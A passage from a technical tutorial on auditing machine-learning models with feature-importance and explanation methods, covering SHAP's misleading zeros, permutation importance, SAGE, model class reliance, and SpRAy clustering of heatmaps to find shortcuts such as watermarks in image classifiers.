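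The submodular-pick score did only slightly better than random deletion on both tasks. Deleting the first few words it selected had no more effect than deleting randomly chosen ones. Both alternatives did much better from the first deletion on. Average importance did slightly better on sentiment, and the homogeneity-weighted score did better on the 20 topics, where a word may matter a lot for one topic and hardly at all for the others.

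This is consistent with the evidence that submodular pick helps people compare classifiers, because a score can be good enough for choosing examples to read even if it ranks words incorrectly. But the score should not be used to measure what a text classifier depends on.

The better-performing scores also have drawbacks for an audit. In the invented archive where "Posting" decides 900 messages, "God" 80 and a poster's name 20, all three words have an average importance of 1, because the average reflects how strongly a word acts when it is present and ignores how often that happens. The homogeneity weighting would lower the score of a shortcut that pushes documents towards several classes, even though an auditor would want to know about it.

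### When a score of zero is wrong

A model can still depend on a feature at the bottom of the ranking, so an aggregate SHAP value close to zero is not enough reason to drop the feature or to tell a regulator that the model ignores it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this with a function of two features and a dataset whose points all lie on a ring. The first feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every point of the ring, yet the function clearly varies with that feature there.

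This is possible because interventional SHAP combines the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another. Many of these combinations fall in the hole of the ring or outside it, where there are no data. The function's values there affect the SHAP values on the ring, and can be chosen to cancel the first feature's contributions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found such values by dividing the plane into a grid (three by three cells is enough) and solving a linear program. The program required zero SHAP values in the cells that contain data, and maximised the difference in output between two cells that differ only in the first feature.

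A smaller invented case is easy to check by hand. A bank's customers are a quarter single people, a quarter married people and half businesses, whose marital status is "not applicable". The model gives these scores:

| Customer type | Single | Married | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private customer | −1 | +1 | 0 (never occurs) |
| Business | +3 (never occurs) | −3 (never occurs) | 0 |

The average score over real customers is 0. To explain the score of a single person, SHAP considers two orders:

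1. If marital status comes first, SHAP draws the customer type at random. Half the draws give −1 and half give +3, for an average of +1. The status "single" has therefore raised the expected score by 1.
2. If customer type comes first, SHAP draws the marital status of a private customer from the whole file, and the average is 0. Adding "single" then lowers the score to −1.

The two changes cancel, so marital status gets a SHAP value of zero. They also cancel for married people, with the signs reversed, and for businesses both changes are zero. The aggregate SHAP value of marital status is therefore zero, even though it alone determines whether a private customer scores −1 or +1. Customer type gets all the attribution, −1 for single people and +1 for married people, although both are private customers.

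In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) criticise SHAP more generally for this dependence on the model's behaviour far from the input. They warn that it can mislead analysts about subgroups, such as patients whom a factor affects differently from everyone else. Their alternative varies the features only slightly around each input and scores each feature by how much holding it fixed reduces the variation in the output.

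Bhattacharjee and colleagues keep SHAP but change which cases the auditor averages over. They define the *extended support* as every combination of feature values in which each value occurs somewhere in the data, even if the combination itself does not. Their main theorem is that the SHAP value of feature $i$ is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output there can be computed without feature $i$.

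The auditor shuffles each column of the data separately before running SHAP. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but breaks the links between columns, so the new rows are a sample from the extended support. The auditor doesn't have to change the SHAP software. In the bank example, about an eighth of the shuffled rows are single businesses, for which marital status has a SHAP value of +2, and another eighth are married businesses, for which it is −2. The aggregate value for marital status therefore rises from 0 to 0.5.

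A second theorem covers scores that are small but not zero. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and feature $i$ has an aggregate SHAP value of at most $\varepsilon$, calculated entirely on the extended distribution $\mu^*$ (the distribution of the shuffled rows). Then some function $g$ that never uses feature $i$ satisfies

$$\int \big(f(x) - g(x)\big)^2\,d\mu^*(x) < d^2\varepsilon.$$

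A similar bound applies to KernelSHAP, the most popular method for approximating SHAP values, but it includes an added error term for the finite sample. This bound holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values badly.

The bound is loose when there are many features. A constant guess of 0.5 uses no features and is never off by more than 0.5, so its mean squared difference is at most 0.25. With 20 features, the theorem's bound is lower than that only if the aggregate value is below $0.25/20^2$, or about 0.0006. The theorem also averages the difference over shuffled rows, and the difference could be larger on real rows.

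Shuffling can also raise false alarms. If a model responded to marital status only for businesses, marital status would get a positive score, although no real business has one. Shuffling therefore suits an auditor who wants to claim that a model does not depend on a feature, and who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a dependence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for discarding features, since better methods exist. They also constructed their counterexamples deliberately, so we don't know how common misleading zeros are in practice.

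### Adding direction and uncertainty

Several recent papers report more than the size of each feature's scores. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which studies models that score language models' answers, adds a correlation that shows the direction of each feature's effect and a summary of how high the feature ranks in individual cases. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared local with averaged scores inside a language model and found that averaging lost the direction of effects.

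*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal. It ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP value, keeps the top few, and fits a linear regression to the model's outputs using only those features, all on a common scale. For each feature, the resulting table lists the SHAP score, the regression coefficient with a confidence interval, and how much the coefficient changes when the auditor resamples the data. The table also includes the regression's fidelity, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces.

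Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can outrank another on SHAP importance and still have a coefficient of zero. Their example model adds a multiple of $x_1^2$ to a multiple of $x_2$, where $x_1$ is symmetric around zero. Large values of $x_1$ in either direction raise the output, so no straight line captures the effect. For the product $x_1x_2$, both coefficients and the fidelity would be zero, while both features would have SHAP scores of 0.5. From these numbers, an auditor would know that the features matter in a way that a simple direction cannot describe.

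In 100 runs on artificial data with a known mixture of linear, curved and interacting effects, more than half of the top-ranked features had no clear direction. For the features with linear effects, the table always gave the right sign. Kim and colleagues then trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on seven real datasets. For a power plant dataset, every top feature had a clear direction and the fidelity was 0.98. For bike rentals, 36% of the top features had an interval that included zero, and the fidelity was 0.40.

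In a model of Californian house prices, median income ranked first, with a coefficient of 0.78 and an interval from 0.76 to 0.80. Average occupancy, the number of people per household, ranked second, but its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07, and varied widely between resamples. An auditor who saw only the SHAP ranking might have reported that crowded housing lowers the predicted price, or that it raises it. The coefficients in the table support neither claim.

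Even a clear coefficient is an average, so it can be positive when the feature lowers the output for a minority of cases. A narrow interval means only that the average is precise. The intervals also don't account for the method's use of the same data to choose the features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest separate tables for subgroups when one regression fits the model poorly.

The SHAP scores are also uncertain. From 100 random images, an auditor would get a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.22 for the tag's average score in model A. Approximation errors add to this, because errors that would cancel in a signed average accumulate in an average of absolute values. Whitehouse and colleagues derive confidence intervals for a more ambitious target, the mean absolute SHAP value of the true relationship between the features and the outcome. They show that fitting a model and averaging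 its SHAP values gives a biased estimate of that quantity, and that ordinary confidence intervals are invalid unless the model is unrealistically accurate. Their corrected intervals would help a bank learn which features predict default, but an auditor could not use them to find out which features the bank's current model uses.

Rankings can also change when a model is retrained, as a bank might do every few months. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared the SHAP rankings of 100 models of credit card default. The top variable ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, but the order of features in the middle varied considerably. If a bank finds that income matters most, that might therefore still be true after retraining, but a postcode ranked ninth would probably change position.

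## Measuring importance on the whole dataset directly

Other measures use the model's errors and need no local explanations. The auditor takes a dataset with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether borrowers repaid them, removes the information in one feature, and records how much the average error rises. The auditor can remove the information in several ways, and the choice can move a feature from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

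### Shuffling, retraining and sharing out

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, removes a feature by shuffling its column. The auditor measures the model's error on the original data, shuffles the values of feature $j$ among the cases, runs the same model again and subtracts:

$$\text{PI}_j = E\big[L\big(y, f(x'_j, x_{-j})\big)\big] - E\big[L\big(y, f(x)\big)\big].$$

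Here $L$ is the error on one case, for example the squared difference between outcome and prediction, and $x'_j$ is the value from another, randomly chosen case. This is Fisher and colleagues' reliance measure, written as a difference instead of a ratio. The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so auditors usually average over several. The method takes little computation because it requires no further training.

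Another way is to delete the column and train a new model without it. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference for Regression* proposed this in 2016 as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = E\big[L\big(y, f_{-j}(x_{-j})\big)\big] - E\big[L\big(y, f(x)\big)\big],$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the new model. Fisher and colleagues call the result "algorithm reliance", because the training algorithm is what the two models have in common.

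SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) considers every combination of features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the predictive value of a set $S$ of features as the drop in error from knowing them:

$$v(S) = E\big[L(y, f_\varnothing)\big] - E\big[L\big(y, f_S(x_S)\big)\big].$$

The constant $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average output, and $f_S(x_S)$ is its average output when only the features in $S$ are known. SAGE replaces $v_S(x)$ with $v(S)$ in the SHAP formula, so a feature's score is the drop in error from adding it, averaged over every order of adding the features.

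The scores add up to the model's total improvement over always predicting the average. An auditor could get the same scores by computing SHAP values for the error on each case and averaging them without taking absolute values. Covert and colleagues instead estimate the scores directly from random orderings of the features, which took between 100 and 10,000 times fewer runs of the model in their tests.

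### Two models that are never wrong

Suppose the outcome $y$ and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal, with mean 0 and variance 1. One model averages the two features, $f = (x_1+x_2)/2$, and another uses only the first, $f = x_1$. Both have a squared error of 0.

Shuffling $x_1$ replaces it with an unrelated value $x'_1$. The averaging model then misses by $(x'_1 - y)/2$. The difference between two unrelated values with variance 1 has variance 2, so the squared error rises to

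$$\tfrac14 \times 2 = 0.5.$$

The model that uses only $x_1$ is off by the full difference $x'_1 - y$, and its error rises to 2. That is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the average, because the model now bases each prediction on another example's value of $x_1$.

Retraining without $x_1$ doesn't reduce accuracy in either case, since the new model can use $x_2$ and still predict perfectly. A bank that reported only the retraining result could truthfully say it doesn't need $x_1$, even if the model it runs uses only $x_1$.

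The table adds SAGE, along with conditional versions of SAGE and permutation importance. The conditional versions fill in a missing value only from cases that match on the known features.

| Measure | Averaging model: $x_1$ | Averaging model: $x_2$ | Model that reads only $x_1$: $x_1$ | Model that reads only $x_1$: $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
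| SAGE, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation, conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the marginal measures, which ignore the link between the columns, separate the two models. In *xplainfi*, a software package for computing such measures, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish questions about one fitted model, the training procedure that produced it, and the process that generated the data. Retraining measures the training procedure, so permutation importance or marginal SAGE is better for auditing the model in use.

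Retraining without one feature at a time also understates importance when features overlap, because if two features are duplicates, the model can use either one in place of the other and both look useless. Covert and colleagues trained thousands of models on random subsets of features and measured how well the sum of the features' scores correlated with each model's performance. For German credit data, the correlation was 0.26 for scores from leaving out one feature at a time and 0.96 for both SAGE and permutation importance. For breast cancer data with 50 genes, it was −0.04 for leaving out one feature and 0.86 for the other two methods. One remedy is to remove overlapping features together. In the example, removing both columns raises the error from 0 to 1, an effect that single-column scores don't show.

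### Combinations that never occur

A well-known weakness of permutation importance is that it can test a model on unrealistic combinations of features. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men. The training data contains no such cases, so the model's output for them, and therefore the importance score, depends on how the model extrapolates.

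They tested the effect on simulated data with ten features and known weights. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the forests and networks ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9. The ranking was still correct for linear models, because they extrapolate along the same straight line everywhere.

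A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depended only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ was strongly correlated with $x_1$, so nearly all the data lay along a diagonal. Near the diagonal, the forest responded almost entirely to $x_1$. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from real cases at one end of the diagonal or the other, and in some trees $x_2$ determined which end. Shuffling moves many cases into those corners, which gives $x_2$ a high score.

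This score has some use in an audit, because the forest does respond to $x_2$ in the corners, and an applicant with an unusual combination of features might one day fall there. But the score gives the corners far more weight than they have among real applicants, so it is a bad guide to how often or how strongly $x_2$ affects those applicants.

The distortion can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) examined a regression model of Boston house prices that included products of pairs of features. It was the most accurate of the three models they selected. Permutation importance ranked land zoned for large plots first, with a score of about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so shuffling this feature made the model far worse than guessing the average price for every house. SHAP, which also combines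 values from different houses, gave the tax rate a score of 448 for a house the model priced at 6 (in thousands of dollars). One of the artificial houses used to calculate that score had a predicted price of about −1,000.

Borgonovo and colleagues then restricted the shuffling so that the new cases stayed close to real ones. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each feature to a standard bell-shaped scale according to the rank of its values.
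2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others on that scale, and keep the prediction errors.
3. Shuffle only the errors and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The score for zoned land fell from 220 to 0.72, and the tax rate and access to highways became the most important features. But a second method of generating realistic values left the zoning score at 54, so restricted scores depend heavily on how well the method imitates the real data. The first method reproduces the real distribution exactly only if the features, once converted to the new scale, follow a joint normal distribution. In the same study, unrestricted shuffling had much less effect on a random forest trained on the house prices, so the size of the problem varies from model to model.

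### What conditional measures change

Restricted shuffling is a form of conditional permutation importance, which draws the new value of $x_j$ from its distribution given all the other features. It avoids impossible combinations such as pregnant men, but the score measures only the information in a feature that the others do not supply. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that the true conditional score of feature 1 falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula stays the same. With perfect correlation the score reaches zero, as it does in the table even for the model that uses only $x_1$. An auditor who finds a conditional score of zero for postcode therefore can't conclude that the model does not use postcode.

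Like observational SHAP, conditional SAGE can make the opposite mistake and credit a feature that the model never uses. Take the model $f = x_1$ and suppose that only $x_2$ is known. Conditional SAGE averages the model's output over cases with that value of $x_2$. Since $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, this average is $x_2$, which predicts the outcome perfectly. $x_2$ therefore gets all the credit when it comes first in the ordering and none when it comes second, so its average share is 0.5. Conditional permutation importance cannot make this mistake, because redrawing a column that the model never uses leaves every output unchanged.

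The correlation needn't be perfect. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, show the effect with two features whose correlation is 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. For an ideal model, knowing only the second feature removes 36% (0.6²) of the error. It comes first in half of the orderings, so it gets 18% of the total credit.

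Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that marginal and conditional scores agree only if the features are independent. Covert and colleagues define SAGE conditionally but used marginal sampling in their experiments because it is easier, so a reader who knows only that an auditor used SAGE can't tell whether the scores are marginal or conditional.

Conditional measures also need an extra model of how the features relate to each other. Ewald and Bothmann point out that conditional permutation requires only the distribution of one feature given the rest, while conditional SAGE requires the joint distribution of all the missing features, which is harder to estimate. Some samplers work only for continuous features, and those that handle both numbers and categories tend to be slower.

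### Comparing and testing the scores

Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that some of these measures are more closely related than their procedures suggest. They prove that, for squared error and the best possible predictor, the retraining score is half the conditional permutation score. Under those conditions, both scores measure how much the best prediction would change, on average, without the feature. They also argue that ordinary permutation importance gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to the prediction, because a well-trained model doesn't use it.

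Their aim is scientific discovery, and they use the model as a stand-in for the process that generated the data. These results are less useful to an auditor, because she can't assume that the bank's model is the best possible predictor or that it has learned to ignore useless features. The forest, for example, had not learned to ignore $x_2$ and responded to it in the empty corners.

The measures also differ in how much computation they need and how easily an analyst can attach a margin of error. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) lists retraining as supporting statistical inference, but gives it the highest rating for computation and shuffling the lowest. It marks both as vulnerable to distortion by correlated features.

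Burk and colleagues explain which test suits each kind of claim. For a claim about a fixed model, the auditor can compare the model's errors on each test case with and without the feature, then test whether the average difference is above zero. For a claim about the training procedure, she has to train repeatedly on different random parts of the data. Because these training sets overlap, the resulting scores are not independent, so an ordinary t-test would understate the uncertainty and she needs a corrected one. Published recommendations range from 10 to 25 repetitions, and the package warns users who run fewer than 10. It offers no confidence intervals based on SAGE's own variance estimates, because nobody has established how often such intervals contain the true value.

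Testing many features creates false positives. If a model has 50 irrelevant features and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, she should expect two or three to look important by chance. For exploratory work, Burk and colleagues recommend controlling the share of findings that are false. When avoiding any false positive matters most, they recommend a stricter standard, which limits the chance of even one.

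### From one model to its successor

A precise and statistically sound score for today's model may be wrong for next year's. The example with $y = x_1 = x_2$ allows infinitely many perfect models of the form

$$f_w = w\,x_1 + (1-w)\,x_2.$$

Shuffling $x_1$ raises the squared error of $f_w$ to $2w^2$, so the score can be anything from 0 to 2 if the weight $w$ is between 0 and 1. If negative weights are allowed, $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ is just as accurate and has a score of 18. All these models fit the data equally well, so a small change in the training procedure could replace one with another.

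Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the whole range, which they call *model class reliance*. The analyst chooses a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The Rashomon set $\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)$ contains every model in the class whose expected error exceeds the reference model's by no more than $\varepsilon$. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Model class reliance runs from the lowest to the highest reliance on the feature within that set:

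$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \text{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} \text{MR}(f)\Big],$$

where $\text{MR}(f)$ is the reliance of model $f$ on the feature. If the maximum is low, no accurate model in the class relies much on the feature, and the bank can drop it at little cost. If the minimum is high, every accurate model in the class must rely on it. With a wide range, an audit of one model reveals almost nothing about its successor, and the auditor has to repeat the work after retraining.

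Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to the system, so they studied models that predicted its scores from public records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relied on those features as much as COMPAS did, which nobody outside the company could check. Computing the range is also practical only for fairly simple classes of models, and Fisher and colleagues describe computing it for neural networks as an open problem.

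Another response to disagreement between models is to average them. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging the importance scores of separate models with combining the models' predictions and measuring the importance of the combined model. The results can differ even for simple models. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ have permutation scores of 2 and 0 for $x_1$, which average to 1. Their combined prediction, $(x_1+x_2)/2$, has a score of 0.5 for $x_1$.

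Paillard and colleagues favour combining the models before measuring importance, rather than averaging the models' separate scores. Averaging the scores smooths out random variation but keeps the errors caused by each model's imperfections, whereas a combined model is usually more accurate and so closer to the real relationship. Their experiments on standard benchmarks and on protein data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, supported this. This is good advice for finding which proteins predict a disease. But if a bank makes its decisions with a single model, the scores of an ensemble it never deployed are not evidence of what those decisions depend on.

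### Small groups disappear in the total

These measures average over the whole dataset, so a strategy that affects few cases gets a low score, however strongly it affects them. In the invented loan model, postcode matters only for applicants in the middle income band. Suppose that a fifth of applicants live in flagged postcodes, regardless of income. Shuffling then switches an applicant's postcode between flagged and unflagged with a probability of $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. If a quarter of applicants are in the band, shuffling changes 8% of all decisions. At the private bank, where only one applicant in a hundred is in the band, it changes 0.32%, so the error rate can rise by at most 0.32 percentage points, or about three cases in a test set of a thousand. Postcode would rank near the bottom, although it determines the decision for everyone in the band.

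Even those three cases may not show up in the score. If some of the changed decisions become correct and others become wrong, their effects on the error rate cancel. A feature can therefore decide many individual outcomes and still score zero, like the random reference number in the bank's file.

A local explanation of a middle-band application can show that postcode decided it. Calculating the importance score separately for that income band would show the same thing, and comparing accuracy between subgroups might too, but only if the auditor already suspects which group to look at. She can also look for a few large values among many zeros in the per-case changes in output before averaging them, but those changes are themselves local explanations.

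Photographs pose the same difficulty here as they do for submodular pick. A source tag may sit in a different corner of each picture, so there is no "tag" column to shuffle or delete. Single pixels are poor substitutes. When Covert and colleagues retrained on images of handwritten digits, leaving out one pixel at a time, accuracy hardly changed and the scores were meaningless. An auditor has to discover that the tag exists and mark where it appears before measuring reliance on it. Heatmaps of individual photographs are one way to find it.

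## Grouping explanations to find distinct strategies

A model can give the same label to a photograph with a source tag and one without, but if it relies on the tag, the two heatmaps will differ. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which uses such differences to sort all the heatmaps for a class into groups. An auditor can then look at a few examples from each group instead of thousands of heatmaps. Each group may reflect a distinct strategy, but the auditor still has to test whether it does.

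### Dividing the output among the pixels

SpRAy can start from various attribution methods. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). A neural network computes its output in layers, and each unit combines signals from the layer below. LRP works backwards. It divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, and so on down to the pixels. Unit $i$ receives

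$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two lower units contributed 2 and 1 to its activity, they receive 4 and 2.

No relevance appears or disappears on the way down, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

LRP's conservation rule also holds for regions, so an auditor can add up the scores in each part of an image without changing the total.

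Conservation does not guarantee that each pixel gets the right share, since dividing the output equally among all pixels would also satisfy the rule but explain nothing. LRP has several variants that define contributions differently. One counts only positive contributions, and another gives every input of a unit the same share, which produces blurrier heatmaps.

The choice of explainer determines which strategies grouping can reveal. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained neural networks to play the video game Breakout, in which a good tactic is to dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks so the ball bounces around behind it. As training went on, LRP assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel. Gradient heatmaps of the same networks gave the tunnel no weight, so grouping those heatmaps would probably not have revealed the tactic.

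### From heatmaps to a graph

SpRAy then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a small grid, adding up the scores in each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 × 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. For each heatmap, find the $k$ most similar ones. Link two heatmaps if either is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Lapuschkin and colleagues set $k$ to the logarithm of the number of images.
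4. Turn the links into a matrix called the graph Laplacian and compute its eigenvalues. The number of eigenvalues at or near zero, before the first large jump (the *eigengap*), suggests how many groups there are.
5. Run an ordinary clustering algorithm on the eigenvectors to assign each heatmap to a group.
6. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group and work out what they have in common.

A small invented example shows how the eigenvalues count groups. Take six horse photographs and shrink each heatmap to two cells, the corner where a tag would be and the rest of the picture. The corner's share of the relevance is 0%, 5% and 10% in photographs 1 to 3, and 80%, 85% and 90% in photographs 4 to 6. With $k=2$, photographs 1 to 3 link only to one another, and so do photographs 4 to 6. The similarity matrix has a 1 for every link:

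$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every photograph has two links. The matrix $D$ has these counts on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the Laplacian is

$$L = D - W = \begin{pmatrix} 2&-1&-1&0&0&0\\ -1&2&-1&0&0&0\\ -1&-1&2&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&2&-1&-1\\ 0&0&0&-1&2&-1\\ 0&0&0&-1&-1&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A number $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of $L$ if some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Lv = \lambda v$. The vector $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$ marks the first three photographs. Multiplying it by the first row of $L$ gives $2-1-1=0$, and the other rows also give 0, so 0 is an eigenvalue. The vector $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$ gives 0 as an eigenvalue a second time, and the other four eigenvalues are all 3. The jump from 0 to 3 comes after the second eigenvalue, so there are two groups.

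Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose photograph 3 has a faint tag, and the corner gets 41% of the photograph's relevance. Its nearest neighbours are now photographs 2 and 4, which adds a link between the groups. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is zero, because the graph is now connected, but the largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue. The eigenvector for 0.44 is roughly $(1, 1, 0.56, -0.56, -1, -1)$, and the signs of its entries match the two groups. With enough photographs between the groups, the jump would disappear.

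The number of neighbours also limits how small a separate group can be. With $k=3$, each photograph in the example would link to at least one in the other group, because its own group contains only two others. In general, a group can separate completely from the rest only if it has more than $k$ members. For a class of 500 images, the natural logarithm gives $k=6$, so such a group needs at least seven images.

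### Horses, hurdles and aeroplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers of the PASCAL VOC photographs, a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the local patterns in several regions of an image and passes the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision scores of 81.6% and 80.5%, so nobody could have told from their test results that they worked differently.

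For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues for "horse" jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The four groups corresponded to a horse and rider, a source tag in portrait-format photographs, a source tag in landscape-format photographs, and the hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The two source tag groups reflect the same shortcut, so the number of groups can exceed the number of distinct strategies. They were presumably separated because the tag lands in a different part of the grid once portrait and landscape heatmaps have the same shape.

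The neural network's heatmaps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves. The tag covers so few pixels that sorting the photographs by appearance would not have revealed it.

When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car changed the classifier's output to "horse". These tests show that the classifier depends on the tag. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output. The researchers already knew about the tag from reading heatmaps one by one, so in this case SpRAy recovered a known shortcut.

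Classifiers can do better on the same photographs for different reasons, so it helps to compare their explanations as well as their accuracy. Both classifiers found a higher share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. These photographs often showed the horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network did well on that pose.

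SpRAy revealed a problem with the "aeroplane" class that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The eigenvalues for this class had unusually large gaps, and one small group of heatmaps had high relevance along the top and bottom borders. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had extended each photograph by copying the pixels along its edge. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands at the top and bottom.

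The researchers then filled the extra space in other ways. On aeroplane photographs, random noise lowered the average "aeroplane" score the most, while sky-blue bands lowered it less than cropping or randomly coloured bands did. On photographs of other things, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score, and they raised it more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network therefore depends on the padding, although most of the relevance in aeroplane photographs still lay on the aeroplane.

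In both cases, the evidence of dependence came from changing the images. A group of similar heatmaps shows only that the explainer scored those images similarly. The auditor still has to work out what the images share, and several features may fit, such as the tag, the corner it sits in or the photographer's style. If the explainer is wrong about the model, the groups will be wrong too.

The auditor should also examine the largest group, because a shortcut that a model uses on nearly every image does not produce an unusual group. The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water around them in almost all the boat photographs, and treated parts of the boats as evidence against "boat". The heatmaps formed one main group with one or two weakly separated subgroups, so an auditor who assumed that the main group reflected the valid strategy would have approved the classifier.

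SpRAy can also divide a sequence into phases. When it grouped heatmaps from 931 moments in a game of Breakout, one group covered the early game, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, when the network had sent the ball through the tunnel. Grouping the game's screens directly produced many small groups, because the screens change gradually as bricks disappear.

### Scoring the groups automatically

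Reading eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore gave each class a separability score, $\tau$. They divided its heatmaps into groups in several ways, scored each division by how clearly the groups separate, and averaged the results:

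$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C),$$

where $\mathbb{K}$ is the set of divisions and $R(C)$ is the separability of division $C$. The measure, which comes from Fisher discriminant analysis, compares the spread between the groups' centres with the spread inside each group. Applied directly to the relevance shares in the six-photograph example, the ratio is 32 when the groups are clean and 2.3 when photograph 3 lies between them.

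Anders and colleagues first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured about 20% of its images and trained a separate model. They then coloured all the validation images to see whether the model mistook other digits for the one coloured in training. Six digits got high scores. For five of them, accuracy on the coloured images was below 30%, as expected from a model that had learned the colour. The sixth, the digit 1, had a high score even though colouring confused its model comparatively little. The score also missed the shortcut for the digit 8, which had a score close to zero even though its model often mistook coloured images for an 8.

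On ImageNet, they visually checked the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, the ranking agreed well with their judgement of which classes contained a suspicious cue. In the other two sets it was close to random, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained such cues. They found watermarks in images of garbage trucks and cartons, and mannequins that appeared with the class "stole". For "laptop", the top class, a large group consisted of near-copies of the same picture.

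The most clearly separated group is not necessarily a shortcut. For "swimming trunks", the two groups that contributed most to the score at one of the network's inner layers contained good examples of the label. The third showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with trunks but are not a valid reason for the label. An auditor who checked only the top group would have missed it. The score at the input layer would also have been a poor guide, because the groups separated best at the fourth layer, although those for "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input.

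Anders and colleagues also tried looking for outliers in a network's internal activity, which requires no explanations. When they put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in a training set, this search was barely better than chance at finding the patched images. It worked perfectly when they instead put the patch on images of other things and labelled them "aeroplane". They argue that the network still represents a patched aeroplane much like any other aeroplane, so it does not stand out from the rest of its class.

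### An outline in brain scans

*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) combined heatmaps with changes to the input. The researchers trained neural networks to tell 990 brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from 990 scans of people without it, matched for age and sex. Many studies first skull-strip the scans, erasing everything outside the brain. Accuracy averaged 71% on full scans and 82% on skull-stripped ones.

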